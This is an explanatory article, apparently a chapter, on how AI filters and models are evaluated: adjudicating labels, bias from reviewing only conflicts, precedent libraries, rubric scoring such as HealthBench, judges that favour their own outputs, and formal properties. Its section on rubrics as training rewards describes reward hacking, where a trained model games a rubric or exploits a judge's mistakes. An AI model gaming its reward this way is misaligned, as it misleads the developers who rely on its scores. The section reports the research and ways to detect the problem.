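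An expert can replace some of the votes. If two labelers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they are both right on 72.25% of requests, disagree on 25.5%, and are both wrong on 2.25%. If an expert settles the disagreements and is right on about 90% of them, 95% of the labels are correct. This takes about 2.3 judgments per request, compared with three for the majority vote. But even a perfect expert would leave the 2.25% uncorrected, because the labelers agree on those requests and the expert never sees them. If the labelers share a misunderstanding, that share is much larger.

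### One senior expert, a discussion or a weighted vote

Moll and colleagues relied on one senior hematologist, which is cheap and applies one standard to every case but leaves that person's mistakes unchecked. The hematologist also drafted the questions and later classified how serious the system's errors were. An independent oncologist classified 46 of the 115 differing answers without seeing the hematologist's classifications. The two mostly agreed, but by no means always, with a kappa of 0.67 across six categories.

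In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two residents independently graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means that the signs are too uncertain to call the knee healthy or diseased. Their agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.18. They then met to discuss and resolve the cases where their grades fell on both sides of the boundary between healthy and diseased. The final grade was 1, or uncertain, for 23 of the 50 X-rays.

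Some images with identical sets of initial grades received different final grades. Such images can still differ in details that the discussion is meant to consider, so the different outcomes are not necessarily mistakes. But they mean that nobody can work out the final grade from the initial grades, or check it without repeating the discussion.

A weighted vote avoids this problem. Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, studied a language model that extracts facts from reports on stroke operations, such as whether the surgeon placed a stent. Hospital staff without formal clinical training had already recorded eight facts from each report. For each fact, the researchers randomly selected 20 cases where the model and the staff disagreed and gave them to six raters. Two senior stroke physicians had votes worth 0.7 each, a fourth-year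 medical student had 0.4, a second-year student had 0.2, and two first-year students had 0.1 each.

Two seniors who agree have 1.4 votes between them, and the four students have 0.8, so the students matter only when the seniors split. Even then, the vote is tied at 1.1 each if the fourth-year student sides with one senior and the other three students side with the other. Anyone can recompute the labels from the votes, but the raters do not learn from each other, so a dust spot that only a first-year student noticed would change nothing. The physicians also matched the final labels at least 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their skill because their own votes largely determined those labels.

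How often the experts sided with the model varied widely between facts. They did so in all 20 conflicts about whether a patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, but in only 1 of 20 about whether the surgeon had widened an artery inside the skull with a balloon. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reports describe this rare procedure in too many different ways. The experts judged only what the reports contained, while the staff had also used hospital tables with more details, so the experts could have voted against a staff member who was right about the patient.

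For the filter, the choice depends on why the labelers disagree. If they tend to overlook things, the experts need to talk to each other. If they understand the requests but disagree about where to draw the line, a published voting rule at least shows whose judgment the company has adopted.

### The bias from reviewing only conflicts

The stroke researchers chose to review cases where the model had disagreed with the labels. This saves time, but if the company corrects a score this way, the score will be biased. Suppose the filter differs from the reference label on 60 of 1,000 requests, so its measured accuracy is 94.0%. Experts review those 60 and side with the filter on 25. Correcting those 25 labels raises the measured accuracy to 96.5%.

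The review could not have lowered the score, because the company had already counted all 60 conflicts as errors by the filter. Nobody has reviewed the 940 requests on which the filter and the label agree. If both are wrong about 20 of these, the filter is right about the other 920 and about 25 of the conflicts, or 945 requests in total. Its true accuracy is then 94.5%, and the review has moved the estimate from 94%, which was 0.5 points too low, to 96.5%, which is 2 points too high.

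Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find claims in summaries of news articles that the articles did not support. In one dataset of 235 summaries, the two models and the existing human label did not all agree on 41. Two of the researchers reviewed only those 41 and treated the other labels as correct. After this correction, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

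Two other features of the procedure could have favored the models. The reviewers saw each model's answer and its reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussing the case, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models being tested. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong, as Atasoy and colleagues argue, but the new scores do not show how accurate the models are.

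Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect standard, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. In a more careful example, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and ran a third test on 86 conflicting results. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers published these figures but did not change any results, because they had used the third test only on conflicts and it had its own limitations.

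A company that wants to correct its score also has to review some of the cases where the judges agreed, because agreement is weak evidence when a failure looks much like a success. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write that an AI tutor that politely gives in to a student's mistake can sound like one that corrects it tactfully. They recommend that evaluators report how often judges disagree and, where feasible, have people check a subset of the results.

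The filter company could give its experts a random 300 of the 940 requests on which the filter and the labels agreed. If the experts overturn 6, about 19 of the 940 are probably shared errors, and the corrected accuracy is about 94.6%. The company could also have experts review cases where labelers who have not seen the filter's output disagree with each other, as Moll and colleagues did. This would still miss some wrong labels, but the choice of cases would not favor the filter.

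### Decided cases as precedents

A settled label applies to one request, but the experts' work would be more useful if it also guided later decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) borrows the legal distinction between civil law, which relies on codified rules, and common law, which relies on earlier rulings. A company can likewise give its moderators or its filter a written policy, a collection of decided cases, or both.

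Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Case Repositories* how to build such a collection for AI systems, as a complement to written principles. They tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice, starting with 33 cases, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that affect which kind of answer is appropriate, such as whether children play the games and what data the advertisers collect. A language model then wrote variants of each case that differ in one of these facts. In the last step of the process, members of the public rate possible responses, ranging from a refusal to specific advice, for appropriateness and risk of harm.

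*Case Law Grounding* (2023) sets out how to use past decisions: find cases that may be relevant, select those that count as precedents, and use them to decide the new case. Either people or a language model can follow these steps. Supporters hope this makes agreement easier. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, people can often agree on what to do in a particular case even when they cannot agree on a principle or what it means.

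Precedents are also easier to change than a trained model. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that retrieves decided cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote over their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library of cases without changing the model. The test data contain 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which receive a different label under the new policy. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) stores each decision with the reasons for it, so that a model can apply those reasons to new images.

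Precedents help with verification by giving someone who defends a verdict a decision to cite. They also make inconsistency visible. If experts allow one request and block a nearly identical one, they have to name a difference that matters or overrule one of the decisions. But precedents do not provide a requirement that a program could check. Suppose the experts have allowed a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a new request asks the same thing but adds that the writer is furious with a roommate. Someone still has to judge whether the addition matters.

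A collection may also have the fewest cases where the company needs them most. Feng and colleagues expect ambiguous cases, and cases on which people have no firm opinion, to make weak precedents. Courts, by contrast, often set precedents in cases that were hard to decide. If the filter uses the collection when it runs, the company needs other cases to test the filter.

### Objections to a settled label

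Another panel might have decided differently, and this can change a study's conclusion. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in the 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI. The students' accuracy, scored against the labels in the public dataset the images came from, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant gain. Scored against the new panel's labels for the 27 images it could classify, their accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

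Part of this change came from leaving out the 23 uncertain images, since the original labels showed no significant gain on the other 27 either. But the gain also disappeared when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the uncertain ones either all as healthy or all as diseased. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that two sets of expert labels supported different findings, and do not claim that their panel was closer to the truth.

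Defenders of adjudication can reply that a company can measure this problem by giving a random sample of settled requests to a second panel that has not seen the first panel's decisions. If the panels differ on 3% of requests, an error rate below 1% shows that the filter agrees with the first panel, but not that it agrees with experts in general. The company could also name one panel as the final authority, as a legal system names its highest court. The requirement would then be definite, and the company could verify the filter against it. But validation would remain an open question, because the panel's decisions might not protect users from harm.

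Consensus may also reflect rank. When a radiologist and two residents agree on a label, it is hard to tell from the result whether the residents were convinced or just deferred. Deferring is sometimes sensible, since the senior person usually knows more. A company can keep the votes from before the discussion and count how often the final label matches the senior person's vote. It can also have the experts exchange written reasons anonymously and vote again in private. An advantage of Zhong and colleagues' weights is that anyone can see how much rank counted.

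The hardest objection to answer is that a settled label hides the fact that a case was contested. For this reason, *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) left its reviewers' disagreements unsettled. The paper studied AI systems that check treatment recommendations like those made by tumor boards, the groups of specialists who plan cancer treatment. Two oncologists independently reviewed 50 invented lung cancer cases and labeled each recommendation as supported, partially supported, unsupported, or impossible to judge for lack of information.

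The two oncologists agreed on 34 of the 50 cases, with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary sample. One oncologist matched the researchers' labels in all 50 cases. The other agreed on 19 of the 20 recommendations the researchers considered unsupported, but on only one of the ten they labeled as having insufficient information.

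In seven of the 16 disputed cases, details such as the patient's general condition or earlier treatment were missing. One oncologist applied the written definition, which required these details, while the other considered the genetic evidence sufficient. Three more cases concerned a drug that was approved but might not have been the best choice. The oncologists disagreed about whether "supported" means that a treatment is permissible or that it is the best one, and about how much a doctor must know before recommending it. If a senior adjudicator had simply picked a label for each case, the disagreement would have looked like 16 mistakes by one oncologist.

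An adjudicator can decide such questions, and a filter needs some decision because it must either block a request or pass it on. The company can still keep the experts' original votes and recorded reasons with each label. It can then report one error rate for requests on which the experts agreed from the start and another for those they had to settle.

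## Breaking a judgment into written criteria

The two oncologists who read "supported" differently might have agreed more often if the form had contained two questions, "Is this drug approved for this cancer?" and "Would another treatment be better?" A rubric splits a judgment into criteria in the same way.

### The case for small questions

An expert can often list what a good answer to a particular question must contain, even though nobody can define a good answer in general. For example, if a man tells a chatbot that he has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, a doctor knows that the answer must tell him to call an ambulance. If doctors write down such requirements for thousands of questions, they have something close to a specification, although it covers only those questions.

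Small yes-or-no judgments are also easier to make. A labeler can tell whether an answer mentions an ambulance just by reading it, while deciding whether the answer is good requires her to weigh its accuracy against its tone and length. Someone else can check her yes-or-no verdict in seconds. A developer who thinks a score is unfair can dispute a single criterion, which is hard to do with a grade of 6 out of 10. Language models seem to benefit as well. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of AI models on professional tasks, is built around an earlier OpenAI finding that models are more accurate when they classify a specific claim, such as whether a response contains an apology, than when they rate the response's overall quality.

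The company with the filter could also break "harmful" into separate questions: whether the user asks how to injure someone, whether a full answer would add anything to what a school textbook contains, and whether the user mentions a target. The labelers' answers might show why they disagreed on 150 of the 1,000 requests. For example, they may all have understood what a user was asking for and disagreed only about how easy the information is to find.

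### Writing the criteria

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade students' work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each quality, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no criteria. Most of the recent tests of AI models in fields such as medicine use atomic rubrics.

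Each criterion should cover only one thing. "Explains the risks and suggests seeing a doctor" is a poor criterion because an answer may do only one of the two. Criteria should also not overlap. If one is "recommends an ambulance" and another is "conveys urgency", a single sentence can earn the points for both. The criteria should cover everything that matters, since qualities missing from the list don't affect the score. The writer then gives each criterion a weight, with negative weights for things an answer should not do.

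Maloo's method starts from the mistakes a plausible answer would contain. In one task, a manager needs a performance improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. A conventional plan would ask the engineer to take part in code reviews, but he could later tell a court that his colleagues had refused to cooperate. One criterion therefore requires goals he can reach alone. People can agree that relying on colleagues' cooperation is a mistake here without agreeing on the ideal plan.

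Good criteria take a lot of work. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 2,500 Chinese medical cases and 30 criteria for each. In a pilot, shorter lists left out important content, and longer ones spread the evaluation across minor details. A physician took about 8 to 16 hours to write a case with its criteria, and an independent review took another 2 to 4. By comparison, a labeler might spend a minute on a request to the filter.

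A language model can write criteria much faster than experts can, but it misses many that they would include. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared generated criteria with experts' lists in *From Structure to Validity*. Their best method covered 57% of the experts' criteria according to one model judge and 44% according to another. They also tried selecting the criteria that best separated good sample answers from bad ones and that different judges applied most consistently. About 18% of the criteria selected this way no longer fit the task's requirements, so a criterion can do well on both tests and still measure the wrong thing.

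### HealthBench

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Most conversations end with a user's question, and the model under test writes the next reply.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why patients need insulin, 7 for instructions on monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A model judge decides on each criterion separately,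 and the score is:

score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / sum of all positive points

Here the positive points add up to 22. An answer that misses only the 6 points for the fear of needles, and loses 2 for being too technical, scores (16 − 2)/22, or 64%. The overall result is the average score across conversations. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) point out in *ExecRubrics* that this formula treats the criteria as independent and that the meaning of each one still depends on the judge.

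OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers met each criterion, and compared 60,896 of these verdicts with the majority verdict of physicians. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of times the judge and the physicians both gave it, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times the physicians did.

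Suppose the physicians consider a criterion met in 70 of 100 answers. A judge that labeled every answer "met" would agree with them 70% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for an average of 0.41. A judge that correctly labeled 60 of the 70 successes and 18 of the 30 failures would average 0.73.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could stand in for one of the physicians as a judge, but the standard is modest because physicians often disagree about these verdicts. The comparison also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

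Even a good judge will rarely judge every criterion on a list correctly. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion and edited them to violate exactly one. Two model judges identified that criterion, and no others, in only 27% and 34% of cases. The judges may still have been good at single criteria, because a judge that is right about 90% of criteria, with independent mistakes, gets all 11 right only 31% of the time.

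Later replications suggest that the choice of judge affects scores. Inspect Evals used a cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, and obtained 22% for GPT-3.5, compared with 16% in OpenAI's paper. GPT-4o scored 32% in both. The stronger model o3 scored 51% on a subset of 250 conversations, compared with 60% in the paper. A judge that makes more random mistakes would produce this pattern, because its mistakes raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. The use of a subset may also explain some of the gap for o3.

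By 2026, HealthBench had become standard in research on rubrics, and in April OpenAI introduced a successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions that clinicians ask. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of its examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models. The benchmark also includes far more of the hardest conversations than a random sample would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for the regular GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers by physicians.

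Physicians working without AI had done much worse on the original test, scoring 13%. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Physicians probably scored low because they write short answers and the criteria reward thoroughness, not because their advice is bad by the standards of their own profession. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 8% concern the quality of communication. A model can therefore outscore physicians by mentioning more things, whether or not the longer answer is better for the patient.

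### Why a sum can reward the wrong answer

Suppose doctors write four criteria for the man with chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Urges him to get emergency care | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains what may be causing the pain | +5 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | met | met |
| Makes up a medical fact | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 5/18 = 28% | 8/18 = 44% |

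Answer A plainly tells him to call an ambulance but includes an invented statistic. Answer B clearly explains the possible causes but never suggests that he get help. B scores higher, though it could lead to his death.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw of weighted rubrics. Raising the weight of emergency care is only a partial fix, because the weight needed grows as other criteria are added. Emergency care would have to be worth more than 16 points for every answer that urges it to beat every answer that does not. If the doctors then added 30 minor criteria worth 2 points each, it would have to be worth more than 76.

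A sum also ignores how criteria interact. The filter company might give a request points for asking which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and more points if the user is furious with a roommate, because the combination is worrying. But the second criterion would add just as many points to a furious user's request for a pasta recipe.

The usual remedy for serious omissions is a gate, a set of mandatory criteria that an answer has to meet before anything else counts. Each of Maloo's 223 tasks has 15 criteria, five of them mandatory. An answer that fails any of those five scores zero. Otherwise its score is

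0.40 + 0.35 × g + 0.25 × i

where g and i are the shares of criteria it meets in two further groups of five, for thoroughness and for excellence. If urging emergency care were mandatory, answer B would score zero.

The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of the tasks. Models that scored zero still met about half of the remaining criteria, so a weighted sum would have given them substantial credit for polished work on the wrong problem. But a gate also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge recognizes each success 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer passes all five mandatory criteria only 77% of the time.

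Zheng and colleagues use a threshold instead. An answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of the 30 criteria, about as many as the physicians' answers met. It then earns credit for the tenth and each further one, so an answer that meets 15 criteria scores 6/21, or 29%, rather than 50%. This removes the reward for scattered details, but all 30 criteria count equally, so an answer could still pass without meeting the one that matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in it.

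Dhole and colleagues have a language model turn the criteria into a short Python program, which can express conditions that a sum of scores cannot. For example, if the patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can penalize a recommendation of amoxicillin and reward other antibiotics. It also gives the same answer the same score every time, and anyone can read its rules.

The programs were not always accurate, though. On pairs of health answers from HealthBench, the best of nine versions preferred the better answer 53% of the time. A model judge with written criteria did so 52% of the time, and GPT-5.5 without any rubric 64%. On a dataset of arguments, the figures were 91%, 76% and 90%, respectively. For the health answers, Dhole and colleagues used a few general criteria instead of the ones physicians had written for each conversation, which may explain why neither kind of rubric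 did much better than chance.

More elaborate weighting does not seem to improve the average result much. Qian and colleagues compared four ways of combining the same verdicts, and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. But they did not test gates, and an average over ordinary answers is weak evidence about rare ones like answer B.

### Behavior documents as general rubrics

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave in any conversation, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can use one as a very general rubric by giving it to a model judge with a conversation and asking whether the response complies. But because the criteria have to fit every conversation, they include instructions such as "assume best intentions", which leave much more to interpretation than a question about an ambulance.

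Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much judges disagree about such a document. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Three models then checked 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against the complete Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%.

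Pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42, about the same as for the filter's three labelers. Zhang and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations.

Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 judged the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. In another, o3 faulted an explanation of how banks assess loans for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet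 judged the explanation purely educational.

Some requests may leave a model no way to comply with its written rules. If a question could come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, refusing it violates the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering it violates the safety rules. According to the judges' majority, all five OpenAI models broke the rules on 9.7% of the requests where their behavior differed widely, compared with 0.7% of those where they behaved alike. The rules can also be too coarse to distinguish between different responses. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defense, some models only refused, while others also suggested safe ways to protect oneself, and the judges considered all of them compliant.

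Judges also differ in how strict they are. *SpecEval* (2025) compared three judges on documents by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Both gave their own answers slightly higher scores when they applied their own company's document.

### Judges that favor their own answers

Breaking a judgment into small, clear questions might remove such favoritism, since a judge has little room to be generous about a plain fact. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a certain test. Twelve models judged their own outputs and one another's. Pombal and colleagues then divided each judge's miss rate on its own outputs by its average miss rate on unrelated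 models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no favoritism.

Most judges had a ratio clearly above 1 on the coding tests. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. The effect was much smaller on instructions such as avoiding commas, where only two judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

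No program can determine the correct verdicts on HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models. GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave its own almost 11. The Llama models showed no such bias. Four points could easily change which of two leading models scores higher. The bias was stronger for criteria that carry a penalty and for those about communication or emergency referrals. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

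### Clearer criteria without human labels

If judges disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, rewriting it should help. If their disagreements also show which criteria are ambiguous, a company could improve its rubric without paying people for new labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 with three Claude models, a small GPT-6 model and a small Gemini model as judges.

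They used three datasets that already had human ratings. SummEval contains summaries of news articles, which experts rated for qualities such as coherence. The second dataset consists of HealthBench answers with physicians' verdicts, and the third, USR, contains replies from conversations about various topics. For each dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model split the original rating instructions into smaller criteria, 75 in total across the datasets. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, which stayed as they were.
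2. The five judges applied every criterion to a fifth of the data and gave short reasons.
3. Han and Kim ranked the criteria by how often two judges gave different verdicts and selected the most contested ones, at most five, and no more than half of those for any one quality.
4. A language model rewrote each selected criterion once, using the judges' reasons and the examples on which they had split. It added examples of a clear pass and a clear failure where the data contained them.
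5. The judges scored the remaining data with the original and the edited rubrics.

Almost any edit that adds examples might make judges agree more, so Han and Kim included a control. They had the same model edit an equal number of randomly chosen criteria that the ranking had not selected. They also fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and decided to count a rise in Krippendorff's alpha among the judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. These are the changes, with the intervals in parentheses:

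| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with human raters, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

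On SummEval, the procedure increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Editing the contested criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while editing random ones had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the drop was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

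The null results on HealthBench and USR are weaker evidence than the result on SummEval. The edited HealthBench criteria applied to only 15% of the answers in the test, so even a large improvement would have been hard to detect. Han and Kim also warn that failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to the contested criteria than after edits to random ones, though none of these differences was statistically clear.

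Han and Kim's explanation is that the editing model had no information about how the human raters interpreted an ambiguous criterion. Suppose half of the filter's judges take "dangerous information" to include anything that could hurt someone, and the other half exclude information available in any library. Rewriting the criterion to specify one reading will make the judges agree, but that reading may not be the one the company intended. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide how to clarify them.

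They also found a simpler problem with wording. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response that contained only such questions. It correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then marked it as met.

### Criteria as training rewards

Developers use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. Rewards are easy to compute for mathematics, where a program can check the result. Qian and colleagues describe a 2025 method called Rubrics as Rewards that extends this to open-ended questions. A model judge checks each answer against criteria for that question, and the resulting score becomes the reward.

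Training a model on a rubric puts far more pressure on the rubric than testing does. A rubric may rank ordinary answers well and still fail once a model has been trained to score highly on it. Suppose a small change to the model makes it explain the causes of chest pain in an additional 30% of its answers, gaining 5 points in each, but stop urging emergency care in 10% of them, losing 10 points in each. The explanations raise the average score by 1.5 points and the missing advice lowers it by 1, so training favors the change.

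*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after rubric-based training. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same kind preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. The trained model had learned to cover the listed points thoroughly, but its answers had become wordier, less relevant and less accurate. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the judges had applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria covered too little of what makes an answer worse.

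The same paper also describes a separate failure, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having two judges grade the answers every 20 training steps. One judge supplies the rewards, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. If the first judge's scores diverge from the second's, the model is probably learning to exploit the first judge's mistakes. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. But the stronger judge can be wrong too, and the comparison would miss a model that exploited mistakes both judges make.

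Supporters of rubrics can reply that this is how requirements normally improve. When a program satisfies its specification in an unwelcome way, programmers add the missing requirement rather than give up on specifications. Similarly, HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so that models cannot collect points just by writing more. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the requirements that the original rubric was meant to express.

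Revision fixes only the failures that somebody notices, and scoring answers with a rubric doesn't show what the rubric leaves out. In the comparison before and after training, the problem became visible only because judges also gave an overall verdict without the criteria. A company that relies on a rubric therefore still needs some of the overall judgments that the rubric was supposed to replace. It could pick 300 questions at random, ask labelers which of two answers to each they prefer without showing them the criteria, and look at the cases where the other answer scores higher on the rubric. If many of these higher-scoring answers leave out the same thing, the company knows which criterion to add. It then has to test the revised rubric on new questions.

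## Testing and proving the properties that can be written down

People who say they can convey an intention only by example usually also know some general facts about the right answers. Nobody can define a harmful request, for example, but it is easy to write down that a filter's output should not change because a user typed two spaces instead of one. Specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, start from requirements like this.

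A written property covers every request that meets its condition, including those nobody has sent yet, while a label covers only one request. Writing properties down also lets the company use "verification" in its usual sense. It can say it has verified that extra spaces make no difference, and has estimated how often the filter agrees with labelers. Calling both verification would make the estimate sound as firm as the first claim.

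### Requirements that come before the data

Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that trained systems often misbehave by breaking rules that people could have stated before collecting any data. One of their examples is software that labels objects in videos of road traffic using 41 labels. The 243 written rules specify which combinations of labels are possible, such as that a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and cannot move. Six leading models of the time broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever score the researchers required to accept a label. A program can find these violations without knowing what the video shows. Some of the training data also broke the rules.

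Their other example is diabetes, where a patient's risk of developing the disease within six years cannot be lower than the risk within five. The researchers trained separate models for each period from one to ten years, so nothing prevented the predicted risk from dropping as the period got longer. The neural networks predicted at least one such drop for over 99% of patients, and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, did for about 20%. These figures count drops of any size, and Giunchiglia and colleagues expect the drops to do little direct harm. But measuring accuracy would not have exposed the problem, since the method with the fewest violations was also the least accurate at five years.

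Giunchiglia and colleagues propose that developers write requirements first and use them at every later stage. The requirements can determine which data to collect and which labels people may enter. Developers can sometimes build a network that cannot produce a forbidden output, or penalize such outputs in training. If a test fails, they first check whether the requirement was right, then whether the data were.

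Requirements can also come from a company's own promises. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to determine what each test should ask and whether the model should refuse.

### Kinds of property

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey the properties that researchers have stated for neural networks. Four kinds are useful for the filter:

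| Property | Requirement | Example for the filter | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Robustness | A small change to the input does not change the output | An extra space makes no difference | 2 |
| Consistency | Inputs with the same meaning get the same output | A request and its translation get the same verdict | 2 |
| Monotonicity | If one input ranks above another, its output does not rank below | Adding a harmful purpose never turns a block into a pass | 2 |
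| Prohibition | If the input meets condition P, the output meets condition Q | The filter blocks any request that contains a banned web address | 1 |

Seshia and colleagues illustrate monotonicity with loans. If two applicants differ only in income, and the one with the lower income gets a loan, the other should get one too. A tester can detect a violation only by comparing the two decisions. Properties of this kind are called hyperproperties, but those that involve only pairs of runs are in theory not much harder to check than ordinary properties.

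### What someone can prove about a neural network

Albarghouthi writes each property as a condition on the input, a run of the network, and a condition on the output. For example, if every pixel of an image is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in a given photo, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network should give the image and the photo the same label. Infinitely many images meet this condition, so nobody can test them all.

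A proof can cover every input in a range because a network is a fixed series of calculations. Albarghouthi's simplest network computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). For every x between 0 and 0.1, 2x + 1 is between 1 and 1.2, and so is the output. In a large network, the calculated ranges can become much wider than the true ones, so this method may fail to prove a property that holds. Another method turns the network and the property into constraints and searches for a counterexample. In principle it either finds one or proves that none exists, but it takes too long for very large networks.

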